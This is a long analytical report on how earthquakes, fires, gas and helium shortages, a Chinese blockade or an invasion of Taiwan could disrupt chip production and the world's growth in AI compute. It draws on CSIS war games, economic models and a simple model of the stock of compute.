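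Micron scrapped more than 60% of the wafers in process at its Taoyuan site, according to Evertiq's *Taiwan DRAM manufacturers gradually resume production*. The same article cites TrendForce's estimate that the industry would lose less than 1% of the quarter's DRAM. The 60% may refer only to wafers that were inside machines, because if Micron had scrapped 60% of all the wafers in the building, the site would have lost well over a month of output and the industry's loss would probably have been larger. Suppliers stopped quoting memory prices for a few days, but the disruption was less severe than in 1999.

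The January 2025 earthquake was weaker, at magnitude 6.4, but it cost TSMC more. TSMC (2025) put the loss at NT$5.3 billion after insurance, compared with NT$3 billion the year before. The loss was probably larger because the earthquake struck close to Tainan, where TSMC makes its N5 and N3 wafers. Strong aftershocks followed for days. TSMC warned that quarterly revenue would be near the bottom of its $25–25.8 billion range. Revenue came in higher, at $25.53 billion, because the company had already made up much of the lost production.

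### Fires, frost and a bad batch

Fabs recover more slowly when machines burn or go without power for days. In February 2021 a winter storm overwhelmed the Texas grid, and Austin's utility told its largest customers to shut down. Samsung's fab there took about six weeks to return to normal. NXP, a Dutch maker of car chips with two fabs in the city, lost about a month of production. Both companies had some warning and their buildings survived, but the outage lasted for days and also interrupted water and gas supplies.

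On 19 March a plating machine caught fire at a fab in Naka, Japan, owned by the car-chip maker Renesas. The fire burned only about 600 square metres, but it destroyed or damaged more than twenty machines and spread soot through the clean room. More than a thousand people a day, many of them from suppliers and customers, helped clean and rebuild it. Even so, returning to full output took 97 days. After the great earthquake of 2011, just restarting the same site had taken almost three months.

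A fire at SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi, China, in September 2013 comes closest to a clean test of how prices respond to lost supply. The plant made more than a tenth of the world's DRAM, and spot prices rose by about a fifth within a day. TrendForce's *Fire accident at SK Hynix fab causes DRAM price hike* (2013) attributed the rise to the fire. If buyers had lost a tenth of their supply, a 20% rise would imply an elasticity of about 0.6, close to the lowest value in the earlier table of GPU rents. This estimate is uncertain because half the plant reopened within days and the first day's price reflected guesses about the damage. AI companies may also react very differently from computer makers.

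A fab can lose wafers without stopping production. In January 2019 TSMC found that a batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive film, contained a component that its supplier had treated wrongly and that formed an unwanted polymer on the wafers. TSMC noticed only when yields fell, after the chemical had spoiled wafers across a large fab in Tainan. TSMC had spare capacity that year, so it remade most of them in the following quarter.

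In the drought of 2021, Taiwan's government gave chip fabs priority over farms and households for water. No typhoon had made landfall the previous year, and reservoirs in the centre and south were almost empty by spring. The government stopped irrigating more than 70,000 hectares of farmland and cut off households in and around Taichung for two days a week. Chipmakers had to cut their water use by up to 15%, and TSMC, which needed more than 150,000 tonnes a day, hired tanker trucks. Rain arrived around the start of June, so the drought did not show how much further the fabs' water could be cut without stopping production.

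### How the car-chip shortage spread

The car-chip shortage of 2021 began when carmakers closed their factories in the spring of 2020 and cancelled their chip orders. Foundries gave the capacity to companies that made parts for laptops and phones. When car sales recovered that autumn, carmakers had to wait several months behind other customers.

The Texas freeze and the Renesas fire then hit companies that carmakers could not easily replace. Renesas, NXP and Germany's Infineon, which also had a fab in Austin, were among the few large suppliers of microcontrollers, the small processors that run brakes, airbags and windows. A carmaker has to test a replacement chip for safety before using it. Turning to a foundry often meant relying on TSMC, which made around 70% of the world's car microcontrollers even though cars brought in only about 3% of its revenue.

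Fear of running out made the shortage worse, because companies with low stocks order early and order extra. A US Commerce Department survey found that the typical buyer's stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days' in 2021. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told Time in October 2021 that more chips were going into factories than were coming out in products, and he suspected that someone in the supply chain was hoarding them. TSMC started comparing customers' orders with other data to decide who needed chips most urgently.

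The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that carmakers would build 7.7 million fewer vehicles in 2021 and lose $210 billion in revenue. That is about $27,000 per unbuilt vehicle, often because carmakers lacked parts that cost a few dollars. The accidents caused only some of this loss, and their share can't be separated from that of the cancelled orders. A lack of inexpensive parts can also hold up AI servers, as the shortage of power-management chips in 2026 showed.

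### Neon and helium

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 stopped production at two companies, in Mariupol and Odesa, that purified about half of the neon used in chipmaking. Neon is the main gas in the lasers of older lithography machines, which print most layers even on advanced chips. Neon prices rose severalfold, but no large fab is known to have closed. Many chipmakers had built up stocks and found other suppliers after Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 caused an earlier price shock. The 2022 shortage led South Korea to develop its own neon production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*.

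The loss of helium supplies in 2026 was a harder test for fabs. They use helium to cool wafers, find leaks in vacuum chambers and carry reactive gases, and it has no practical substitute in most of these uses. At the start of March, Iranian strikes stopped production at Ras Laffan in Qatar and the Strait of Hormuz closed to most shipping, cutting the world's helium supply by about a third. Taiwan was the most exposed major buyer. It bought nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*).

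Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* predicted that the lost supply would affect fabs within weeks. Helium spot prices had tripled by October, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*. But in November, a chemist interviewed for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) had not heard of any company shutting a plant. She doesn't track the chip industry professionally, so TSMC's record third-quarter revenue is better evidence that its fabs kept running.

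The fabs probably withstood the disruption because chipmakers use only about a fifth of the world's helium and can pay more than most other users. World production was about 190 million cubic metres in 2025, of which Qatar made 63 million. Without Qatar, 127 million remained, more than three times the roughly 38 million that chipmakers use. Other users ran short. A supplier offered one University of Chicago laboratory, for example, half of its previous year's helium.

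Taiwan's helium supply is still precarious. Russia restricted helium exports in April, and China banned them temporarily in July. By then the United States had become the main source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). Most American helium comes from one plant in Wyoming, so Taiwan may have gone from depending on one site to depending on another. Taiwan has no strategic helium reserve, and its chip industry association asked the government in April to create one.

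### Eleven days of gas

Taiwan imported 95% of its energy in 2025, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Iran war tests Taiwan’s energy resilience*. Natural gas produced nearly 48% of its electricity, up from about 17% in 2006, and the last nuclear reactor closed in May 2025. TSMC uses almost 10% of the island's power. When the Iran war began, Taiwan had about 150 days of oil in reserve but only 11 days of gas. Large gas reserves are expensive because the gas has to arrive as a liquid at about −160°C and stay cold in insulated tanks.

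Around a third of this gas came from Qatar. On 9 March the economics minister said that Taiwan needed 22 shipments for March and April and had secured 20 of them within days (Tseng and Ko, 2026, *Taiwan's natural gas supply sufficient through April, minister says*). Australia and the United States supplied much of the replacement. According to Arab48's *كيف تجنّبت صناعة الرقائق في تايوان أخطر أزمة اقتصاديّة في تاريخها؟* (2026), spot prices were still about twice their pre-war level in July, but Taiwan had avoided blackouts thanks to its wealth, including $597 billion in foreign currency reserves. Some poorer countries had to ration energy and close factories.

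The same article put Taiwan's gas reserve at 12 days, compared with about three weeks in Japan and a month in South Korea. Taiwan plans to raise its storage to 24 days by 2027. In March its president announced steps towards restarting two nuclear plants. Taiwan's economics ministry dismissed a July warning by Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, that an energy disruption in Taiwan could devastate the world economy, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026).

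The ministry had just shown that Taiwan could handle a gas shortage by buying more from other countries, but in a blockade the tankers might not reach Taiwanese ports. If no gas arrived, the power stations could make 11 days of gas last about 22 by burning half as much, but Taiwan would lose nearly a quarter of its electricity unless coal plants made up some of it. The fabs could still run if the government put them ahead of homes and other factories. It did the opposite in 1999, though its treatment of farmers in the 2021 drought suggests that its priorities have changed.

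### What survived each time

TSMC recovered within days in 1999 and 2024 because its buildings were still standing, its staff could come to work, and suppliers could send parts and engineers. Renesas took three months because it had to replace machines, but it still had its staff and help from companies across the industry. Recovery takes much longer when the building is lost. In October 2020 a fire burned for more than three days at a fab in Nobeoka, Japan, that made chips for audio equipment and cars. The fab was still closed a year later, and its owner, a subsidiary of Asahi Kasei, had turned to other companies, including Renesas, for replacement chips.

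A long cut-off of Taiwan could remove buildings, staff and suppliers at the same time. Toolmakers might be unable or unwilling to send engineers, skilled staff might leave or join the army, and the fabs that normally help a damaged neighbour would be cut off too. None of the past accidents was close to this severe, so scaling up TSMC's three days would be a poor way to estimate recovery time. If the old fabs are gone, the three to five years that Wei gives for building and ramping up a new one are a better starting point. If they survive but stand idle for months, there is hardly any precedent for judging how many of the machines would still work.

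Past earthquakes slightly understate the risk, because the strongest ones struck far from the main science parks. A modest one near Tainan cost the most. A magnitude 7 earthquake beneath Tainan could do more damage than anything TSMC has dealt with, despite the better anchoring and seismic isolation in its new fabs.

### Full fabs can't catch up

After most of these accidents, companies made up the lost output later. How long this takes depends on how busy the fab was before. If it was running at a fraction *u* of its maximum and lost *d* days of production, it has to run flat out for

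*d* × *u* / (1 − *u*)

days to catch up. After a ten-day stop, a fab that normally runs at 80% needs 40 days, one at 90% needs 90 days, and one at 95% needs 190. A fab that was already full never catches up.

TSMC had spare capacity when an earthquake struck in April 2024, after demand for phones and computers had slumped. Chipmakers still had some when another struck on 27 December 2025, and TrendForce's *Dec. 27 Taiwan Quake* reported that spare capacity and inventory were absorbing the losses. By July 2026 TSMC's utilisation had risen further, leaving little spare capacity.

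TSMC's inventory was worth 87 days of sales that month, and the company attributed the increase mainly to the start of N2 production. A foundry's inventory consists largely of unfinished wafers, so it provides less of a buffer than the same amount of finished chips would. An earthquake could also destroy some of that stock along with the output.

TSMC is expected to make 180,000 N3 wafers a month at the end of 2026. At that rate, it would lose 60,000 wafers in a ten-day stop, plus any it had to scrap. It couldn't begin to replace them until the new fab in Tainan starts production in the first half of 2027, and customers are already waiting for that fab's wafers.

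## Models and war games of losing Taiwan's chip output

A year-long cut-off starting at the end of 2026 would stop TSMC from making more than two million N3 wafers. No past accident has been on that scale, so estimates of the damage come from economic models and war games. The estimates vary greatly, partly because people mean different things by "losing Taiwan".

### What would stop

| Scenario | Power | Materials | Exports | Staff | Tools |
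|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of shipping | at risk if gas tankers stay away | late | mostly continue by air | at work | running |
| Blockade | about 20% of normal by week nine if nothing gets through | stop | stop | at work, but without visiting foreign engineers | idle but undamaged |
| Missile strikes | may fail within hours | stop while ports and airports stay closed | stop | many stay at home or leave | some damaged |
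| Invasion, fabs intact | depends on the grid and the occupiers | foreign suppliers stop deliveries | stop, at least to China's opponents | some flee or refuse to work | no foreign parts or service |
| Invasion, fabs destroyed | no longer matters | no longer matter | none for years | scattered | lost |

Continuum Economics distinguishes a temporary and possibly partial quarantine by China's coast guard from a formal sea and air blockade by its military. Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, explained at *Report Launch* (2025), an event at the Washington research institute CSIS, that of the two only a blockade is an act of war. China therefore has a reason to call its operation a quarantine, whatever its ships are doing.

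Chips are light and valuable and usually leave Taiwan by plane, so ship inspections might hardly delay them. Natural gas is more vulnerable because it has to come by tanker and Taiwan stores little of it. Tanker owners might stay away even if China did not formally ban shipments. FDD's *Chinese Coercion of Taiwan's Energy Lifelines* (2025) describes an exercise that began much like this, with cyberattacks and administrative obstacles that gradually became an undeclared energy quarantine.

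In a blockade, the fabs might run on stockpiled supplies for some weeks, but their chips would pile up in Taiwan. The machines would survive. If they had stood idle, though, exports could take months to restart after the blockade ended, according to Bloomberg Economics (2026).

China could stop the fabs without targeting them. Bloomberg Economics notes that many military targets are close to economic hubs, and that cyberattacks could cut off the fabs' utilities. Hsinchu, where TSMC makes N2 chips, is next to the beaches best suited to a landing. Mickle reports that Taiwan's government discouraged manufacturing there after the Second World War for that reason.

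### The CSIS blockade games

*Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025) describes 26 war games run by a CSIS team on a Chinese blockade of Taiwan set in 2028. Each side had four levels of escalation. China could board ships with its coast guard, attack them with submarines and mines, use open force at sea, or attack Taiwan and American forces directly. Taiwan could keep its forces close to home or attack the ships enforcing the blockade. The United States could join the fighting around Taiwan or extend it to the Chinese mainland.

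In 21 games the levels stayed fixed so the team could study one combination at a time. In the other five, players could escalate as they liked. Each turn represented a week. The team worked out which merchant ships were available, how many got through, and how their cargo affected electricity and daily life in Taiwan.

Energy ran out long before food. Gas lasted about ten days in every game, and without new deliveries coal ran out after about seven weeks and oil after twenty. If nothing got through, electricity fell to 20% of normal by the ninth week, which CSIS considers enough only for emergency services. Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025) reports that all manufacturing, including chipmaking, stops at that level.

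Preparation made a large difference. With bigger stocks and some other measures, Taiwan still had 80% of its electricity in week eight. In a version where it had replaced more of its coal and nuclear power with gas, it had only 20% by then.

When China used submarines and mines and the United States stayed out of the fighting, 40% of the ships bound for Taiwan were lost. American escorts could usually keep the island supplied, but with heavy losses. In one game with escorts, electricity dropped to 35% of normal and recovered by week 20, after more than a hundred merchant ships had been lost. Aircraft were a poor substitute for ships because an airlift would need 860 flights a day just to keep people alive and couldn't carry liquefied gas.

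Two of the five free games ended in a general war, with missiles hitting the Chinese mainland, Guam and Japan. The games show how a crisis might develop under particular assumptions, but five games are too few to estimate how likely a real blockade is to end that way.

The war games also measure military losses, supplies and social effects rather than chip output, but some of their results can help estimate what would happen to the fabs. TSMC uses almost 10% of Taiwan's electricity, so when supply fell to 35% of normal, it would have needed more than a quarter of what was left. At 20%, it would have needed almost half. A government struggling to keep hospitals and water pumps running would probably have shut most of the fabs by then. Chip production could therefore stop for weeks even in a game where the convoys eventually succeeded.

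For *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, Martin, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) held a tabletop exercise in which participants from the US government, Congress and industries that depend on chips talked through a scenario. According to RAND, the research organisation that published the study, the exercise revealed no good short-term responses to a Chinese attempt to unify with Taiwan.

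### Estimates of the economic damage

The smallest estimate comes from BCG and SIA, who in 2021 considered a year without any Taiwanese chips. According to the Taipei Times, they counted lost sales at Taiwanese chipmakers and at the electronics companies that buy from them.

Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict* covers more industries, using research from 2022. Rhodium adds up $1.6 trillion of annual revenue at companies that need Taiwanese chips, $565 billion of Taiwan's other trade, and $270 billion of Chinese trade that might lose its financing. It stresses that the total is activity at risk, not lost GDP. Hunter (2023) nevertheless wrote in a Fortune article, *After Israel and Ukraine*, that a blockade "would cost the global economy" $2 trillion.

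McKinsey wrote the US chip industry's confidential 2022 study, and Mickle revealed its results in 2026. The study estimated that Taiwan "enabled" roughly $10 trillion of world GDP. Bloomberg Economics' estimate of the cost of a war is similar, but this is a coincidence, because McKinsey's figure measures how much economic activity depends on Taiwan.

*U.S. exposure to the Taiwanese semiconductor industry* (Jones, Krulikowski and colleagues, 2023), a paper for the US government's International Trade Commission, estimated changes in prices.

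| Study | Method | What stops, and for how long | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCG and SIA | lost sales of chipmakers and electronics companies | Taiwan's chips, one year | $42 billion for Taiwanese companies, up to $500 billion for electronics makers |
| McKinsey | not public | Taiwan's chips, duration not public | US output down 11% ($2.5 trillion), China's down 16% ($2.8 trillion) |
| Rhodium Group | sum of revenue and trade at risk | all of Taiwan's trade, annual figures | well over $2 trillion at risk |
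| Jones and colleagues | effect on the US market for logic chips | major disruption of imports from Taiwan, duration not given | prices up 59%, US production up 5% at most |
| Bloomberg Economics | industry, trade and financial models | blockade, one year | world GDP down 5.3%, US down 3.2% |
| Bloomberg Economics | same | war between the US and China, one year | world GDP down 9.6% ($10.6 trillion), US down 6.6% |

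Bloomberg Economics has published the clearest account of its method. It starts from Taiwan's share of capacity in 2024, which was 62% for the most advanced logic chips and 31% for the rest. It assumes that factory output falls in line with chip supply, so a blockade cuts production of smartphones and similar products by 60% and of cars and home electronics by 30%. It then estimates the effects on suppliers, such as metal producers that sell less when factories build fewer cars, and adds the damage from tariffs and a fall in financial markets.

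The industries that use chips directly produce almost $6 trillion of value a year, so cutting their output by 30 to 60% would cost between $1.8 trillion and $3.5 trillion. A 5.3% fall in world GDP would be about $5.8 trillion, so at least $2.3 trillion of the blockade's cost must come indirectly, through suppliers, trade restrictions and financial markets.

### Why the estimates differ

War and sanctions explain much of the range in cost estimates. Bloomberg Economics' war scenario costs nearly $5 trillion more than its blockade scenario because trade between China and the United States ends, ports close and China stops exporting its own chips. Almost half of the war scenario's total of about $10 trillion has causes other than the shortage of Taiwanese chips in the blockade scenario. Bloomberg's earlier *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan* (January 2024) gave a similar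 total.

McKinsey considered only what would happen without Taiwanese chips, so war can't explain why its estimated loss for the United States is more than three times Bloomberg's for a blockade. The most likely reason is a more pessimistic assumption about replacing the missing chips, but confirming this would require the study itself.

A car contains between 1,000 and 3,500 chips, according to CSIS's *Taiwan's Semiconductor Dominance*, and about 18% of carmakers' chips come from Taiwan. If every car model needed at least one Taiwanese chip and carmakers found no substitute, production would stop. If they could redesign around the missing chips, they might lose much less than 18% of production. Bloomberg assumes a 30% cut, as a compromise between these outcomes. It calculates that world GDP would fall by more than 15% in a war if every chip-dependent industry stopped.

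Similar products can differ greatly in how replaceable their chips are. Bloomberg's analysts think Apple could lose more than 90% of its iPhone sales, because only TSMC's Taiwanese fabs make the processors. They expect personal computer revenue to fall by 30 to 40%, since Intel makes over 70% of the processors. AI accelerators are much closer to the iPhone than to personal computers in this respect. A 62% loss of "advanced" chips understates the risk to the supply of accelerators, because all of TSMC's N3 and N2 production is still in Taiwan.

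The 59% price rise is also an average over many kinds of chip. ITIF reports that Taiwan makes 44.2% of the logic chips the United States imports. If US buyers lost all of these chips and replaced none, a 59% rise would imply an elasticity of about 1.3, or less if domestic chips are a large part of the supply. If the elasticity were instead 0.6, as estimated earlier from the SK Hynix fire, prices could rise by as much as 160%.

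Chip inventories matter most in a short crisis. Bloomberg Economics expects them to run out within weeks, while McKinsey thought many of the biggest US technology companies could operate for several months. If Taiwan's exports stopped for nine weeks, a company with three weeks of chips would lose six weeks of production, and one with three months of chips would lose none. If exports stopped for a year, the same companies would lose 49 and 39 weeks, so the larger inventory would reduce the loss by only about a fifth.

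Bloomberg Economics chose a one-year duration for simplicity. It considers a war of a few months plausible and expects a real blockade to end much sooner than a year. Rhodium Group's *If China Attacks Taiwan*, written with the German Marshall Fund, uses scenarios of a quarantine lasting several weeks and an invasion that fails after several months.

Bloomberg's estimate that Taiwan's GDP would fall by 12.5% looks far too low for a year-long blockade. Manufacturing accounts for about a third of Taiwan's economy, so if it stopped after nine weeks for lack of electricity, as in the worst CSIS case, that alone would cost more than a quarter of the year's GDP. In 2022 Taiwan's imports equalled 61% of its GDP and its exports 69%, according to a study republished by The Republic of Agora (2024). The economic models would be more convincing if they used the war games' energy figures.

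### Could China run a captured fab?

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that "nobody can control TSMC by force." According to Hunter, Liu's reason was that the fabs depend on a real-time connection with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts and engineering software. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, agrees that keeping the fabs working without imported goods and maintenance would be extraordinarily difficult.

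Liu had a motive to say so, since an invader has less reason to take a fab that won't work. But other analyses support his claim for leading-edge fabs. Yadav and Reason, in a study for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, say ASML's machines might not work effectively for even a day without someone to manage them. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a restrained US foreign policy, says an occupier would struggle to keep TSMC's engineers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* also concludes that China couldn't operate the fabs.

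These arguments are weaker for older chips. Many of TSMC's lines don't use EUV, and Chinese companies have run similar ones for years. SMIC has made 7-nanometre chips without EUV, though slowly and with poor yields. China could also strip some machines for parts to repair others. If enough staff stayed, captured fabs might supply China with older chips for a long time while the N3 and N2 lines gradually failed.

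The captors might also try to finish wafers already in production. If each wafer takes four months to make, TSMC would have about 700,000 unfinished N3 wafers in its fabs at the end of 2026. But accelerators made from them would still need South Korean or American HBM.

Much depends on whether foreign governments would keep suppliers away from the fabs. Yadav and Reason doubt that governments could maintain sanctions for long, because sanctions would hurt everyone involved. Collins and Erickson (2023), in *Silicon Hegemon*, ask whether China could take over the chip industry without invading. Bloomberg Economics suggests that if China gained control peacefully, Washington might extend its export controls to Taiwan. The fabs would then keep their buildings and staff but might lose their American suppliers.

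### Destroying the fabs on purpose

A 2021 article in the US Army War College's journal proposed threatening to destroy TSMC's fabs, so that invading Taiwan would do China too much harm. A reply in the next issue objected that the threat would show America's partners that the United States was ready to destroy the industry that makes them economically important.

Yadav and Reason doubt that a threat to destroy the fabs would be credible, or that it would stop China if it were. Taiwan might also take American advice to destroy them as a sign that American forces weren't coming. Once the fabs were gone, the United States would have less reason to fight for the island.

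Sabotage is more plausible. Destroying the fragile masks, for example, would hurt an occupier more than Taiwan's customers, who would still have their designs and could order new masks after the war. Yadav and Reason consider the third option, evacuating key engineers, unlikely because someone would have to identify the irreplaceable ones in time and persuade them to go.

### How long rebuilding would take

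If the fabs survived a blockade, exports could probably resume within months, but if they were lost, other countries would have to replace them. BCG and SIA estimated that replacing Taiwan's whole foundry industry as it was in 2021 would take at least three years and $350 billion. The newest nodes would probably take longer.

By the middle of 2027, Taiwan should be able to process 320,000 N3 and N2 wafers a month. Replacing that capacity would take about eleven fabs that each process 30,000 wafers a month. The table below assumes that each fab reaches full output four years after construction starts, the middle of Wei's range.

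| New fabs started each year | Half of the lost capacity replaced after | All of it replaced after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 years | 9 years |
| 4 | 5 years | 6 years |

Foreign fabs already under construction would shorten these times a little. Starting four fabs a year looks possible, since TSMC alone was working on about 20 in 2026. But most of TSMC's experienced engineers are in Taiwan, and the faster schedule depends on many of them escaping.

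The supply of ASML's EUV machines could also delay new fabs. If a wafer needs 20 EUV exposures and a machine can do 2,000 a day, each new fab needs ten machines. Four fabs a year would need 40, nearly as many as ASML sold in either 2024 or 2025, when Samsung, Intel and the memory makers were also buying them. N3 will be easier to replace than N2 once the second Arizona fab is running and engineers can copy its process.

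### Does dependence on chips prevent an attack?

Taiwanese leaders sometimes describe the chip industry as a "silicon shield". In one version of the argument, China won't attack because it would lose chips it needs. In another, which CSIS describes, other countries will help Taiwan because they need its chips. Each leading-edge fab that opens in Arizona weakens the second version by reducing that need.

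Bloomberg Economics' figures give the first version some support. China loses 8.9% of GDP in the blockade scenario, nearly three times the American percentage. In 2024 Bloomberg suggested that such high costs gave everyone a strong incentive to avoid a war. A study discussed in War on the Rocks also finds that trade interdependence still deters conflict, but it argues that the usual account of the shield gets the mechanism wrong and that ASML should be at the centre of American thinking about deterrence.

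Others fear that the chips invite an attack. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, warned in 2021 that the United States could go from two generations ahead of China to two behind if China absorbed Taiwan. A Chinese economist said in 2022 that China must seize TSMC if it ever faced sanctions like those on Russia. Capturing the fabs would be a bad reason to invade if they couldn't make leading-edge chips for long afterwards, but leaders could still act on it.

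CFR argues that chips hardly affect China's decision whether to attack Taiwan. China wanted Taiwan long before TSMC existed, so the fabs can't be the reason. They do make war more expensive, but China would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence, whatever the economic cost. Rhodium and the German Marshall Fund similarly argue that Xi might decide inaction was more dangerous for him personally than a costly war.

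CFR's view is the most convincing of these. The prospect of economic loss can make China wait when it thinks time is on its side, but is a much weaker deterrent when it thinks it is losing Taiwan for good. Peace so far is poor evidence that the shield works, because China has also had military reasons to wait.

Defense Priorities agrees that chips are neither a strong lure nor a strong deterrent, and concludes that the United States shouldn't fight for them. The economic models are consistent with this in a narrow sense, since they estimate that the United States would lose more GDP in a war (6.6%) than in a year-long blockade (3.2%). But neither figure includes how a Chinese victory would affect later years or American alliances.

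Ben Thompson worries about a different motive for attack. He argues in Stratechery that if the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to destroy TSMC. He says AI, unlike nuclear weapons, depends on factories that Chinese missiles could destroy without an invasion. Thompson therefore wants the United States to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's chips and use TSMC's fabs, but block sales of chipmaking machines to Chinese fabs. He was disagreeing with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

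Thompson is right that a country has one less reason to spare the fabs if it would lose nothing when they were destroyed. But China would still lose a lot, as Bloomberg's estimates show, because it also depends on Taiwan for many ordinary chips. A strike would not remove the accelerators already in American data centres. It would make most sense if America did not yet have a decisive lead but China expected it to gain one, and Chinese leaders would have to be very confident of that forecast to start a war over it. Thompson's remedy also has a drawback, since the chips would help China build the military AI that Amodei fears.

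### How likely is a conflict?

Most published assessments of the danger China poses to Taiwan are qualitative. In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, who then led US forces in the Indo-Pacific, told the Senate that the threat could become real within six years. Many defence planners doubted that China could move so quickly. Swift said in 2025 that the testimony had overemphasised 2027.

In February 2026 Bloomberg Economics said the probabilities of an invasion and a total blockade were low for now, but thought the risk of conflict could only rise. It thought the most likely of its five scenarios for the next five years was a further increase in tension short of a major crisis. Continuum Economics thought the probabilities were likely to be lower in 2026, because Xi might use that year to persuade Trump to weaken the American commitment to Taiwan.

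A survey that CSIS published in 2024 asked experts to suppose that China was already seeking unification by force. On that assumption, 89% of Taiwanese experts and 64% of American ones thought a blockade likely or very likely within five years. Such results can easily mislead because they concern the method China would choose and don't measure the probability that it would act.

Calling the probability of war "low" is too vague for deciding how much to spend on protection. "Low" could reasonably mean anything from 0.5% to 5% a year, which over ten years is a 5% to 40% chance of war. If a war cost $10.6 trillion, the expected loss would be between $53 billion and $530 billion a year.

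## Calculating how much compute a disruption would remove

If TSMC's fabs stopped, the accelerators already in data centres would keep running, and AI companies would lose only new deliveries. The figures below are calculations that extend past growth under stated assumptions, and a real cut-off could turn out quite differently.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures computing power in H100-equivalents. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the number for Nvidia's H100, so one of Google's TPU v7 chips counts as about 2.3. The comparison uses each chip's theoretical maximum speed.

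Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. The total had tripled in a year, so about 13 million of the 20 million had been sold during 2025. Deliveries have since become much larger. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. By comparison, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2025.

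### The basic model

Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. A factor of 2.5 a year is a continuous growth rate of *g* = ln 2.5, or about 0.92 per year. At that rate, quarterly sales of computing power double every nine months.

Let *f* be the compute flow when the disruption starts, in H100-equivalents per year. If the flow has always grown at rate *g* and no chip has ever retired, all past deliveries add up to a compute stock of *f*/*g*. Without a disruption, this stock would be e^(*gT*) times as large after *T* years. In a disruption, suppose a constant share *r* of the original flow continues. It adds *rfT* to the stock, so the disrupted stock is *f*/*g* + *rfT*. Dividing this by the undisrupted stock gives the share of trend that remains:

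(1 + *rgT*) / e^(*gT*)

| Share of the original flow that continues (*r*) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 19% | 8% |
| 0.3 | 51% | 25% | 12% |
| 1 | 77% | 45% | 24% |

In the last row, deliveries stay at their original level instead of growing, and after two years the world still has less than half the computing power it would otherwise have had. In a long disruption, most of the loss comes from growth that doesn't happen, so saving a tenth of the original deliveries makes little difference.

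The uneven pace of past growth hardly affects the result. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times the 13 million H100-equivalents sold in 2025, the stock at the end of the year will be about 53 million. Another year at the same growth rate would raise it to about 137 million, so a total stop would leave the stock at 39% of trend, compared with 40% in the model. Errors in the size of the stock matter even less. Most of Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips could be off by half in either direction, but an error that affects every quarter equally cancels out of the ratio.

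The growth rate matters much more. If capacity would otherwise double each year, a total stop would leave it at 50%, 25% and 13% of the trend level after one, two and three years. If it would otherwise grow 3.3 times a year, Epoch AI's earlier estimate for total capacity since 2022, a stop would leave 30%, 9% and 3%. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

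Deliveries also seem unlikely to keep growing 2.5 times a year for three more years. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar rises by about 49% a year, so spending would have to rise by 68% a year to sustain that growth. Hyperscalers' capex has recently grown at close to that rate, but total AI capex was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026 and would have to reach about $4.7 trillion in 2029. If deliveries would otherwise have levelled off at their current rate, a total stop would leave 52% of the expected stock after one year and 27% after three. The one-year figures are therefore much more reliable than the three-year ones.

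The result also depends on the unit used to measure compute. Newer chips have improved more in memory and in communication between chips than in basic arithmetic. By Epoch AI's measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. If agent capacity kept growing at that rate, a one-year stop would leave 22% of the capacity expected without the stop.

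### A stop of three months

Suppose all chip deliveries stop for three months and then return immediately to the level they would have reached anyway. The stock of compute would have grown by 26% in those three months, so it ends them about 20% below trend. Fabs already running at full capacity can't make up the lost chips, but the loss becomes a smaller share of the total as deliveries continue. The stock is 10% below trend one year after the stoppage begins and 4% below after two years.

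This assumes that TSMC keeps expanding on schedule during the stop. If the new fabs were also three months late, deliveries would resume at their pre-stop rate, and the stock would stay 20% below trend permanently. A stop that delays construction could therefore reduce the stock for longer than one that only interrupts production.

If the fabs had to scrap every wafer in process and each wafer takes four months to make, three months of idle machines would become seven months without finished wafers. The stock would then be 41% below trend at its lowest point and 28% below at the end of the year.

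### When buyers would notice

Deliveries continue for a while after one stage of production stops, because chips already past that stage can still be finished. In its estimates of component use, Epoch AI put wafer fabrication about 16 weeks before shipment and packaging about 8 weeks before. A loss of packaging would therefore reduce deliveries about two months sooner than a loss of wafers.

A later version of the estimate assumes that chips ship 10 weeks after their wafer is finished. If wafers take four months in the fab, about 27 weeks pass between the start of a wafer and the shipment of its chips. Which delay to use depends on which part of production stops. If a fab can't start new wafers but can finish those already in progress, buyers might not notice for half a year, but if the whole fab stops, they have about 10 weeks before shipments are affected.

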